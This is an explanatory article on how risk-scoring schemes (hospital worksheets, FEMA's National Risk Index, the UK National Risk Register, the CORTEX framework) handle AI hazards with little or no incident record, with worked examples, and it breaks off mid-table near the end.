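# Risk scoring for AI incidents that have rarely or never happened

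## What a risk score is made of, and what happens when there is no record

Risk scoring gives each hazard a number so that people can rank hazards and decide where money and attention should go first. Governments, hospitals and insurers do it, and AI developers have begun to do it for their own systems. The score usually combines how often the event happens, how many people or assets it could reach, how much harm it does, and how well anyone can respond. Frequency is normally estimated from the record of past events, but for the gravest incidents AI might cause, that record is empty or a few months old.

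Suppose an official has to rank two AI hazards. One is fraud with cloned voices, in which a grandparent hears what sounds like a grandchild begging for money. The other is a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI-run attack that blacks out a national power grid for weeks. She has figures for the fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. Those totals cover every sort of AI-related crime; victims of "distress" calls like the grandchild one reported losing over $5 million. The blackout has no recorded cases, and from that she can't tell whether to estimate its frequency as once a century, once in ten thousand years, or never.

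### The components

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, whether or not it has ever occurred. Voice-clone fraud and the blackout are both hazards. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led to actual harm. The *base rate* is how often a kind of event has occurred in the past, per year or per unit of exposure. In the FBI figures, the base rate for AI-related crime is roughly 22,000 complaints a year, based on a single year of data.

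*Exposure* means the people, systems or assets a hazard could reach, or the amount of activity in which it could occur. For a cloned voice, that is more or less everyone with a telephone. *Vulnerability* is how badly they would suffer if the hazard struck. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses, which works out at about $112,000 per complaint, against about $28,000 for everyone else. (Part of that gap may simply be that older people have more savings to steal, which one could just as well file under exposure. The border between the two is not sharp.)

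*Damage*, which many sources call severity or impact, is the harm done by one event, measured in a stated unit. In this example, it is about $40,000 for the average AI-related complaint. *Response capacity* is the ability to contain an event and recover from it, which lowers the damage. For instance, an FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before the thieves can move the money. In the 3,900 cases it took up in 2025, across all types of fraud, it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%.

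A *composite risk index* combines several component scores into one. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring framework for AI systems, uses a weighted composite index. Deepfake and synthetic-media abuse is among the five highest-scoring groups of vulnerabilities on that index.

### Two definitions of risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm will occur and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them. The natural reading is to multiply probability by damage, which Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, describe as the dominant technical approach. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that "probability", "severity" and above all "combination" are open to different interpretations, which can lead to different results, and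 that the European Commission has so far presented no specific method for the calculation. They also worry about "risk hacking", because companies that would like a lower classification sometimes calculate the risk themselves.

To estimate the probability, someone first has to define the event it refers to, such as a failure in one conversation or a failure anywhere in the system in a day. If a failure has a one in ten million chance of occurring in each conversation, a system that holds a hundred million conversations a day will have about ten such failures a day.

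Once the event is fixed, the product gives the expected annual loss, which is the average loss per year with each possible loss weighted by its yearly probability. Suppose the blackout would cost $893 billion (a number chosen to make the arithmetic easy). At a probability of one in a thousand per year, its expected annual loss is $893 million, equal to the losses from all the AI-related crime in the FBI figures. At one in a hundred it is ten times that amount, and at one in ten thousand it is a tenth. Three or four years without a blackout are compatible with all three probabilities, so the official's ranking depends on a probability that nobody has observed.

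Multiplying probability by loss is open to another objection, even when the probability is known. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the product a simple but insufficient definition of risk, because it serves only a decision maker who cares about average losses. A government that could absorb $893 million of fraud every year but not a single loss of $893 billion has good reason to treat the two hazards differently, even though their average losses are the same.

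People who manage floods and earthquakes usually use a different definition. *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines risk as the potential loss over a specific period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* shortens this to hazard × exposure × vulnerability, leaving out capacity. "Hazard" has a slightly broader meaning in this formula because it includes how likely and how strong the harmful event is. If any component is zero, there is no risk, as with an earthquake in an empty desert, where there is nobody to harm.

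Zanotti and colleagues apply this scheme to three kinds of AI system. With a system that detects skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system, which picks the videos and advertisements people see online, does little harm to any one person, but it influences virtually every user of some very large platforms, so the main concern is exposure. Social robots in the care of older adults reach few people and mostly make what the paper calls social errors, such as misreading an emotion, so the main concern is how vulnerable the users are. All three systems could have the same probability times damage, and that number alone wouldn't show what to do about them. The components help because they point to different remedies. Governments dealt with the hazard of asbestos by banning it, closing a bridge that shows signs of failure reduces exposure, and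 a spam filter makes its user less vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues present this as a further analysis of the same quantity, not a rival definition.

The breakdown also helps with a hazard that has no record, because data on exposure and vulnerability often exist before anything has gone wrong. Nobody knows how likely the AI-run blackout is, but a grid operator knows how many homes the network supplies, and a hospital knows how many hours its generators will run. Most of the uncertainty is then in one component, the likelihood of the hazard, rather than in the whole score.

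How far this helps depends on the hazard. A companion paper, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), points out that with general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks its designers never planned for, it is hard to say who will be exposed or how vulnerable they will be, because nobody can foresee all the uses. That seems right for an open-ended hazard such as "misuse of a chatbot", but it applies less when the target is known, as with a power grid.

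### Three reasons for an empty record

A frequency at or near zero can come about in three ways, and they need different corrections.

The event may be truly rare, in which case the record is sound but too short. A longer or wider record usually yields a frequency that is small but above zero. Paté-Cornell gives an example from the 2011 tsunami that caused the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. A few decades of measurements are a poor guide to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, but records for the area go back to the year 840. A later analysis used them to estimate the probability of such an accident, both with a constant rate of earthquakes and with the rising rate that the records suggested. Extending the record this way is possible for hardly any AI hazard, because mass use of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, began less than four years ago, after OpenAI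 launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

An event may also be missing from the record because the technology is too new. Zanotti and colleagues use the philosopher van de Poel's term "experimental technologies" for technologies whose risks are hard to estimate because there is little operating experience with them. They note that language models also show abilities that nobody foresaw during training, some of which appear only when developers scale the models up. Waiting for a longer record is therefore of limited use, since its early years cover weaker systems with fewer users. It is better to estimate the risk from evidence other than historical frequency and revise the estimate as experience comes in. The engineers who designed the first nuclear power plants were in this position, and Paté-Cornell recounts that their best source of experience was the reactors in US Navy submarines.

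AI probably has no equivalent of the submarine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, observes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, but that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a similar contrast with medicines. When a drug damages the liver, laboratory tests reveal it, doctors record it, and researchers can count the cases. With frontier AI, some important harms may be ones nobody has imagined yet, so there is no category in which to count them.

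People easily mistake novelty for rarity, and they do so with older technologies too. Before the 2010 BP disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, the well had several near misses. According to Paté-Cornell, the crew hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch.

The remaining possibility is that the event happened but nobody recorded it. The FBI did not track AI-related complaints as a separate category in 2023 or 2024. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported that the 2025 edition was the first with a figure for AI-related losses. An official who relied on the earlier editions would have found no base rate for AI fraud, because the FBI had not counted it separately, not because it hadn't happened.

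FBI figures probably still undercount AI-related losses. Victims reported losing $632 million to investment scams with an AI connection, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the FBI concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. Some of those scams presumably involved no AI, so the gap alone cannot establish this, but undercounting is still plausible because victims do not notice a good voice clone. Ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays, is a clearer case. The FBI received 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI, with total losses of $0. It says its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, time, wages and equipment, and that some victims give no amount, which makes the overall total "artificially low".

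To correct the count for underreporting, one divides it by the estimated share of events that reach the record. If one AI-related crime in ten led to a complaint, the true number for 2025 would be about 220,000. This method works for the fraud figures but not for the blackout, which has a recorded count of zero, because zero divided by any reporting rate is still zero.

### Chance and ignorance

A low likelihood score can also mean two different things. Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is variability in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the world. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is well balanced, each face has a probability of one in six, and the only uncertainty is which face will come up, which no amount of study can remove. If nobody knows whether the die is balanced, the probabilities themselves are uncertain,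 and one can learn about them by throwing the die or cutting it open.

Suppose an assessor gives two hazards the same yearly probability, one in a thousand, and writes "very unlikely" beside both. The first is a hardware fault in a data centre, where engineers have counted a thousand failures in a million machine-years. The second is a new kind of AI catastrophe. Analysts are 99% sure that it cannot happen and give a 1% chance that it can, in which case they would expect it about one year in ten. The average of those two views, weighted by their probabilities, is also one in a thousand.

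If each event then happens once, the estimate for the hardware fault barely changes, because one more failure among a thousand adds almost no information. The catastrophe's estimate rises a hundredfold, to one in ten, because the view that it cannot happen has been ruled out. Research showing that the mechanism works could have the same effect without any disaster. A reader who sees only the words "very unlikely" cannot tell which of these estimates might change.

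One remedy is to report how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) discusses a 2009 method by Flage and Aven in which assessors rate that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. A weak rating doesn't mean the assessment was done badly, since even careful assessors may have little evidence. The rating helps decision-makers choose between acting and gathering more data. For example, a hazard judged "very unlikely" can go to the bottom of the list if the knowledge behind that judgment is strong, but if it is weak, somebody should probably investigate further first.

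Researchers disagree about whether ignorance this deep should be expressed as a probability at all. Paté-Cornell thinks it should. She argues that Bayesian probabilities, which express a degree of belief given all the available information, cover both chance and ignorance and are the right tool for events that have never occurred. Zanotti and colleagues hold that some uncertainty cannot be meaningfully quantified. They give the example of a language model that can write code. Anyone can foresee that somebody will trick it into writing malware, but Zanotti and colleagues do not see how to attach a probability to this before large-scale release. Catastrophic AI risks pose a further difficulty, according to Jackson and colleagues, because experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers that go into them. These are strong objections to a single precise figure but much weaker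 objections to a rough range. The official still has to rank the blackout, and if she leaves it off the list because nobody can quantify it, she is in effect ranking it last.

Other kinds of evidence could narrow the range. Paté-Cornell's list includes data from similar systems elsewhere, tests, models of how a system fails, and expert opinion. She also includes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of chance or a safeguard. Even a count of zero gives some information if we know how many years or uses it covers, and the statistics of extreme losses offer a way to reason from moderate events that have happened to much larger ones that have not. Each of these substitutes has gaps when applied to AI. For instance, tests would ideally be run in conditions close to real deployment, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025)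 calls such test environments intractable.

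## How hazard scores in use treat events that have not happened

Organisations that already score hazards differ in how they treat an event with no record. Some give it the lowest mark on the scale, some have experts set a small minimum frequency, and some leave it off the list. The official scoring the AI-run blackout would therefore get different answers from a hospital, a US disaster agency, the British government and a framework designed for AI.

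### The hospital worksheet

Hospitals must carry out a Hazard Vulnerability Analysis and review it every year, according to CalHospitalPrepare, a Californian website for hospital emergency planners. The analysis ranks hazards, from earthquakes to bomb threats, so that the hospital knows which to prepare for first. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care group, developed a scoring tool for this that other hospitals can use.

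Tools of this kind multiply a rating for probability by a rating for severity, where severity means magnitude minus mitigation. A copy of the *Hazard and Vulnerability Analysis*, a worksheet from the website of the Hospital Association of Southern California (HASC), shows the full arithmetic as filled in by a Los Angeles-area hospital around 2004. Staff gave each hazard seven ratings from 1 to 3, or 0 for "not applicable". One rating is for probability, three are for magnitude (harm to people, damage to property and interruption of services), and three are for mitigation (planning, the hospital's own response and help from outside).

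Despite the definition, nobody subtracts anything. The mitigation scales run backwards, so that 1 means strong mitigation and 3 means little or none, and the worksheet adds up all six severity ratings:

risk = (probability ÷ 3) × (sum of the six severity ratings ÷ 18)

For a local earthquake above magnitude 6, the hospital chose 3 for everything except outside help, which got a 2. The severity ratings add up to 17, so the risk is 3/3 × 17/18, or 94%, the highest figure in the worksheet. This percentage is a relative score, not the chance of an earthquake. A few other rows show how the formula treats frequent and rare events:

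| Hazard | Probability (0–3) | Sum of severity ratings (0–18) | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake above magnitude 6 | 3 | 17 | 94% |
| Mould and mildew | 3 | 13 | 72% |
| Commercial power failure | 3 | 7 | 39% |
| Data system failure | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Dirty bomb | 1 | 18 | 33% |
| Blizzard | 0 | 14 | 0% |

A hazard can receive a probability rating of 1 without ever having happened. The instructions tell staff to consider historical data, but they also allow a "subjective evaluation/best estimate". A probability of 1 caps the score at 33%, however bad the event would be. The hospital gave a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material, the worst possible rating in all six severity columns. It scored the same as a data system failure that had a 1 in every severity column.

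With a probability rating of 1 and the worst rating for everything else, the official's blackout would score 33%, below the 39% that this hospital gave an ordinary commercial power failure. That ranking may make sense for a hospital choosing its next drill. But the score would be the same whether the blackout was expected once a century or once in ten thousand years, since both would presumably count as "low".

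She can enter a 0 instead. The hospital did this for a blizzard, which has a risk of 0% even though its severity ratings add up to 14 out of 18. The Minnesota Department of Health, which points its readers to Kaiser's tool, warns that a hazard with no probability automatically gets a total score of zero. That does no harm for a blizzard in Los Angeles, but the score for a new hazard depends heavily on whether the person filling in the form considers it "low" or "not applicable". An event with the highest possible severity ratings scores 33% if marked "low" and 0% if marked "not applicable".

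The raters in this hospital gave similar events different scores. The worksheet lists the dirty bomb twice, with a score of 31% among technological events and 33% among human-related ones. A third entry, "Terrorism, Radiologic", has a score of 22% because the raters put harm to people at 1 instead of 3. The entries may describe slightly different events, so this is only weak evidence of inconsistency. Still, if every severity rating is at least 1, an event with a probability of 1 can only score between 11% and 33%, and the scores for these three events span half of that range.

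Zeros also lower the averages the hospital uses to compare categories of hazard. Five of the seventeen natural hazards (blizzards, hurricanes, tsunamis, tornadoes and volcanoes) have a probability of 0. The hospital's formula gives natural hazards an average risk of 21% with those five rows and 40% without them. A hospital could therefore make its natural hazards look less serious by listing more events that cannot happen there.

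### A minimum frequency for places without events

Scores for larger areas often multiply their components too. The INFORM Risk Index, which ranks countries by their risk of humanitarian crises and disasters, combines three scores: hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. It multiplies them and takes the cube root (their geometric mean), so a zero on any one makes the result zero. A country with scores of 8, 6 and 4 out of 10 gets about 5.8, slightly below the ordinary average of 6.

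INFORM scores countries rather than single events, so the official could not enter the blackout as a separate line. The blackout would count only if somebody included it in the score for hazard and exposure. The other two scores would still be useful to her, since neither requires a past blackout.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has dealt with the zero problem more directly. Its National Risk Index compares US counties and census tracts, which are smaller areas within counties, on 18 natural hazards. According to *Disaster Risk* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026), the main component of the score is the expected annual loss in dollars. Social vulnerability, which reflects factors such as poverty and housing, raises the score, and community resilience lowers it.

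FEMA calculates the expected annual loss for each hazard as follows:

expected annual loss = exposure × annual frequency × historic loss ratio

The historic loss ratio is the share of the exposed value that an event of this kind typically destroys. Suppose a county has $10 million of buildings in a flood zone. If a flood comes every 50 years and destroys a tenth of their value, the expected annual loss is $20,000.

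The frequency is usually the number of recorded events divided by the number of years on record. FEMA's *Annualized Frequency* explains that this can produce misleading zeros for small areas. Many census tracts have never had a recorded tornado, so their frequency would be zero. Because the formula multiplies by frequency, their expected annual loss and tornado risk score would also be zero, even if the next tract had had several tornadoes.

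FEMA accounts for places without recorded events in three ways, sometimes together. It lays a grid of squares 49 kilometres wide over the country and gives every community the number of events recorded in its square, which works for hail and strong wind. It widens the recorded path or location of an event by a distance that experts choose. For some hazards, including landslides, avalanches and tsunamis, it assigns a minimum annual frequency to places that have no recorded event but whose location puts them at some risk.

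Experts choose the minimum frequency, typically "once in the period of record" or something similar. For tsunamis, FEMA uses a record of 221.7 years, so a minimum of this kind would be about 0.45% a year. The score is then small but not zero, and places with more exposed buildings still rank above places with fewer.

This is a better answer than the hospital's, because the minimum is an explicit number that others can dispute. But it would not transfer easily to AI. Mass use of large language models began less than four years ago, so if the same rule were applied to the AI-run blackout, "once in the period of record" would mean about once in four years, or 25% a year. At $893 billion per blackout, the expected annual loss would be about $223 billion, or 250 times the reported losses from AI-related crime in 2025. FEMA does not suggest using the rule this way, and hardly anyone would believe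 the result. The estimate is so high only because the record is so short, whereas two centuries of data keep the minimum for tsunamis low.

The other remedies don't transfer well either. For a census tract that has had no tornadoes, analysts can use a count from neighbouring tracts because the same weather passes over all of them. For the blackout, the nearest equivalent would be a count of attacks on power grids that did not involve AI, but it is much less clear how similar those attacks are.

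FEMA chose hazards for its index that appeared in at least half of the states' disaster plans, plus a few that could cause catastrophic damage in particular regions, according to its *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023). Subsidence, in which the ground sinks, met the test, but FEMA left it out because no reliable nationwide dataset existed. FEMA therefore gives no score to a hazard that lacks a dataset, even though it can assign a minimum frequency to a place with no recorded tsunami. The index covers only natural hazards, so it would not include an AI-run blackout in any case, but any scheme with the same data requirement would also exclude one.

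The index has drawn criticism over rare and very large events, even for a natural hazard with two centuries of records. FOX 13 Seattle's *FEMA's National Risk Index overlooks Washington's major disaster threat* reports that emergency managers in Washington State questioned how the index treated tsunamis. After a large earthquake, a wave 50 to 100 feet high in places could reach the state's coast in about 15 minutes. A separate FEMA study estimates that tsunamis could cost the country more than $1 billion a year on average. In December 2025, FEMA updated the index with tsunami data that had gone through their first comprehensive national review, which its officials say made the data more accurate.

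Anyone who relies on a minimum frequency should test how much the ranking depends on it with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and seeing how far the results move. In FEMA's formula, doubling the minimum doubles the expected annual loss of every place assigned that minimum. The Government Accountability Office found that FEMA has not used such analyses consistently. In late 2025, FEMA replaced its social vulnerability data with a Census Bureau product that one of FEMA's expert groups had earlier found unsuitable. The vulnerability values changed in more than half of all counties, but FEMA did not determine how this affected their overall risk scores.

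The auditors recommended that FEMA run sensitivity analyses whenever it makes a significant change and publish the results. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent agency, rejected this. It said it had already done an analysis for the 2025 update, which the auditors considered insufficient, and needed no more because it planned no further updates to the index's data. That may be true of the existing index, but it leaves users with assumptions that nobody plans to test.

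### The lowest band of the British register

The British government places each risk on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, rather than multiplying the two. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the scales. Impact runs from 1, minor, to 5, catastrophic, and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, among them human welfare, essential services and the economy. Likelihood also has five bands:

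| Score | Chance of the event within the period |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The period is two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years for all other risks. The government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

For each hazard, assessors score only a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which the guide defines as the worst plausible version after "excluding highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the assessments.

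Excluding extreme scenarios makes planning manageable, since a city cannot prepare for every conceivable flood. But when an AI hazard has no precedent, people disagree about which scenarios are extreme. One expert may regard an attack that blacks out the country for weeks as the reasonable worst case, while another would exclude it as too extreme and plan for a two-day regional outage. The second expert would rule out the longer blackout before anyone had estimated its likelihood.

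A hazard without a precedent can still score above the lowest likelihood band. The clearest example is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The government rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. Nobody has a base rate for an unknown pathogen, but pandemics have happened often enough for assessors to estimate how frequent they are in general.

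There is no such record for catastrophic AI incidents. Other parts of the register show how much the government relies on precedents. The government added two new risks, "digital resilience failure", drawing on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water infrastructure, after reports of attacks on the sector. Its assessment of a national power outage now includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events abroad is sensible, but it doesn't help with an event that has not happened anywhere.

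An event that has not happened will probably be placed in the lowest band of the likelihood scale. Each of the three middle bands covers a fivefold range, but the lowest covers everything from 0.2% down to zero. Chances of 1 in 600 and 1 in a million therefore both score 1, although the first is about 1,700 times as large. If both events would be catastrophic, they appear in the same cell of the grid.

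In the official's case, this hides much of her uncertainty. Her three estimates for the blackout were one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand per year. If she treats it as a malicious attack and uses the two-year period, the chances are about 2%, just under 0.2% and 0.02%. The first gets a likelihood score of 3, and the other two get a score of 1. If an accident with an AI system caused the blackout, she would have to use the five-year period, and the middle estimate would rise to 0.5% and get a score of 2, even though the yearly probability and the damage would be the same.

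This may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. First, the government says that all the risks in the register are realistic, which presumably rules out a one-in-a-million event. This implies a minimum likelihood, though readers cannot see what it is. Second, the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs working generators whether a storm, an engineer's mistake or an AI system caused the blackout, so a precise likelihood is not essential when buying them. It matters much more for prevention. Securing AI systems will not stop a storm, so whoever decides how much to spend on it has to know how much of the likelihood of a blackout comes from AI.

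The register does not place AI as such on its grid. The government distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. It counts the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a different method in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

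That category suits some effects of AI, such as a slow loss of trust in what people see online, but fits a sudden blackout poorly. The government partly addresses this by requiring the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to carry out. The AI-run blackout would therefore appear, if at all, as a higher likelihood for a cyberattack or a power outage.

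But the bands are too coarse to register changes in small probabilities. If AI made an attack five times as likely, raising its chance from 0.02% to 0.1%, the score would still be 1. The same fivefold increase would move an attack with a 1% chance up a band. So the grid is least sensitive to AI's effect on events that have rarely or never happened.

### A score built from recorded AI incidents

*CORTEX* does score AI failures directly, and it takes their likelihood from a record of incidents. Its starting point is the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 1,200 entries. The paper sorts these into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as "discriminatory outcomes" or "training data poisoning". (It says that every incident went into a group, but the counts it prints for the 29 groups add up to only 624.)

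The score has five layers. The first combines likelihood and impact, each on a scale up to 5. Likelihood depends on how a group ranks by number of recorded incidents, so all the likelihood scores would stay the same if every kind of incident became twice as common. Impact depends on the kind of harm, with 5 for physical injury, leaks of personal data and breaches of regulation, and 1 or 2 for problems confined to prototypes and research.

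*CORTEX* multiplies likelihood by impact and puts the product through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. With the product divided by its maximum of 25, and with the setting used in the paper's examples, the formula is:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

The next three layers add five modifiers, also between 0 and 1. They are context (C), which is higher for a system used with children or patients; governance (G), which reflects how strictly the law regulates the system; technical surface (T), or how open it is to attack and malfunction; environmental exposure (E), which is higher for a public system; and residual risk (R), the risk that remains after safeguards. The composite score is a weighted sum:

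score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The fifth layer repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs, to show how much the score could vary.

The paper works this out for a general-purpose chatbot that is open to the public. All 29 groups have the same five modifiers there, which together contribute 0.4375. Only likelihood and impact can then make one group score higher than another:

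| Vulnerability group | Recorded incidents | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 57 | 5 | 5 | 0.770 |
| Toxic outputs and misinformation | 66 | 5 | 4 | 0.756 |
| Breaches of data protection and other rules | 11 | 1 | 5 | 0.595 |
| Adversarial AI use across the infrastructure lifecycle | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0.512 |
| Feedback loop abuse | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.438 |
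| Overtrust caused by the user interface | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.438 |

The last two rows are groups of failures with hardly any record. The paper's description of the method suggests a likelihood of 1 or 2 for rare or emerging risks, but its table lists 0 for both groups, even though each has recorded incidents. Because the score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both groups score zero regardless of their impact. Feedback loop abuse, in which a system learns from biased or manipulated responses, has twice the impact rating of the other group but the same score.

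A catastrophe with no recorded incidents and an impact of 5 would also score 0.438. Unlike the hospital's worksheet, *CORTEX* does not reduce the score to zero, because it adds the modifiers instead of multiplying by them. But the catastrophe itself adds nothing to the score, which comes entirely from the chatbot and its surroundings. *CORTEX* would label the catastrophe "low", a category for risks that an organisation can generally manage and may decide to accept. With a likelihood of 1 instead of 0, the same event would score 0.595 and count as "moderate".

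The fifth layer is meant to represent uncertainty and the possibility of extreme outcomes, but for likelihood it only draws values between 90% and 110% of the original score. An unprecedented event scored at zero therefore stays at zero in every run, however many times the simulation is repeated.

The results also look equally certain regardless of how much evidence is behind them. In the simulation, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.0110 for discriminatory outcomes, with 57 recorded incidents, and 0.0112 for feedback loop abuse, with 3. The estimate for feedback loop abuse is less reliable, because a few more reports could raise its likelihood from 0 to 1 or 2, and the simulation never tries those values.

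Many failures get no score at all. *CORTEX* lists more than 120 distinct vulnerabilities, some included because they may emerge later, but it scores only those with incidents to base a score on. This avoids giving a failure a low score just because little is known about it, but the official still can't place her blackout in the ranking.

She might look for the nearest group that does have a score, which is probably "adversarial AI use across the infrastructure lifecycle". That group includes AI-driven mapping of computer networks and access to them. Its 11 recorded incidents give it a likelihood of 1, and its impact rating is only 2. It ranks 27th out of 29, well below chatbots that make up facts.

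## Rules for combining frequency, exposure, damage and response capacity

Existing schemes combine similar components in different ways. The hospital worksheet multiplies them, INFORM takes their geometric mean, and *CORTEX* uses a weighted sum. Two people who agree on every rating can therefore rank the hazards differently if they use different rules. One way to judge a rule is to rank the hazards in dollars, where multiplication has a clear meaning, and compare that ranking with the one the rule produces from the ratings.

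### Expected annual loss in full

The expected annual loss is a product of four terms:

expected annual loss = exposure × event rate × damage per event × (1 − share averted)

Exposure is the number of people, companies or systems at risk. The event rate is the number of events per year for each of them. Multiplying the two gives total events per year, which most schemes call frequency. Damage per event is the loss in dollars if nobody responds, and it already reflects how vulnerable the victims are. The share averted is the fraction of that loss that a response prevents, from 0 to 1.

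The other units cancel to leave dollars per year. Checking the units guards against the easy mistake of multiplying exposure by a rate that already covers the whole country. For example, multiplying 10,000 frauds a year by 100 million telephone users would give a trillion frauds a year.

The table below applies the formula to three hazards, using illustrative figures. A is voice-clone fraud. B is intrusion into company networks by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. C is an AI-run attack that blacks out one region's power grid, which has never happened.

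| Hazard | Exposure | Events per unit per year | Events per year | Damage before response | Share averted | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 million telephone users | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $50,000 | 80% | $100 million |
| B | 1,000 companies | 1 in 100 | 10 | $20 million | 50% | $100 million |
| C | 10 regional grids | 1 in 2,000 | 0.005 | $100 billion | 0% | $500 million |

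After the response, a fraud costs $10,000, an intrusion $10 million and a blackout the full $100 billion. The blackout is two million times rarer than the fraud but, before any response, two million times as damaging, so without a response their expected losses would be equal. The blackout's expected loss is five times the fraud's only because banks recover most of the stolen money, while nobody averts any of the blackout's damage.

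C's lead depends on its probability of 0.5% a year. At 0.1% it would tie with the other two, and at 0.05% it would come last.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong result unless the terms vary independently. Suppose half of the intrusions in B would cause $1 million of damage each and the other half $39 million, for an average of $20 million. If responders avert 90% of the damage in the small ones and 10% in the large ones, they avert 50% on average, and the formula gives $10 million per intrusion. But the small ones cost $0.1 million each and the large ones $35.1 million, for an average of $17.6 million. An assessor can avoid the error by dividing the total damage averted by the total damage that would have occurred without a response, which gives 12% here.

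Paté-Cornell considers this perhaps the most important reason to prefer numbers to verbal ratings, which generally ignore dependencies of this kind. In her example, three storms converged off the coast of Maine and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another.

### Three hazards and several winners

Most organisations lack figures as complete as those in the table, so they use ratings. Suppose the official rates each hazard from 1 to 5 on frequency, damage and lack of response capacity, so that a higher number is always worse. A gets 5, 1 and 1; B gets 3, 3 and 3; and C gets 1, 5 and 5. These ratings are reasonable for the dollar figures above. The last column shows C again with a frequency rating of 0 instead of 1.

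| Rule | A | B | C | C with frequency 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency × damage | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Geometric mean of all three | 1.71 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 0 |

Multiplying frequency by damage ranks B first and ties A with C. This rule ignores response capacity, so its ranking should be compared with expected losses before any response, which are $500 million each for A and C and $200 million for B. The rule correctly ties A with C, but it should rank B last.

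B scores well because multiplying ratings gives higher scores to hazards rated near the middle of both scales. If two ratings add up to 6, their product is 9 for 3 and 3, 8 for 2 and 4, and only 5 for 1 and 5. A catastrophe without precedent usually has the lowest frequency rating and the highest damage rating, so it gets the lowest of these scores.

The average of all three ratings ranks C first, as the dollar figures do, but the agreement is partly luck. The average gives response capacity the same weight as frequency, although across these hazards frequency varies by a factor of two million and the share of damage that the response fails to prevent varies by a factor of only five. The geometric mean ranks B narrowly ahead of C.

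A frequency of 0 has too much effect under both rules that multiply, because it removes C from the ranking. By contrast, C's average falls only from 3.67 to 3.33, so C stays in first place even if the 0 means that the event cannot happen.

### Why nobody should multiply ordinal scores

These conflicts arise because the ratings are ordinal scores, which give an order but not the distance between ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain the problem. Places in a race are ordinal, so the runner in fourth place did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner in second. An interval scale, such as clock time, also allows addition and subtraction, but only a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, allows multiplication. Most people would refuse to multiply "high" by "moderate", but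 the multiplication looks valid when the ratings are written as numbers, even though the scale is still ordinal.

Only the order of the ranks carries information, so any increasing set of numbers is equally valid. Krisper lists several in use, including 0 to 4 and a doubling series from 1 to 16. The next table keeps every judgement about A, B and C and changes only the numbers. It gives the product of the three ratings, which ranks hazards in the same order as their geometric mean.

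| Numbers for the five ranks | Product (A, B, C) | Average (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 27, 25 | 2.33, 3.00, 3.67 |
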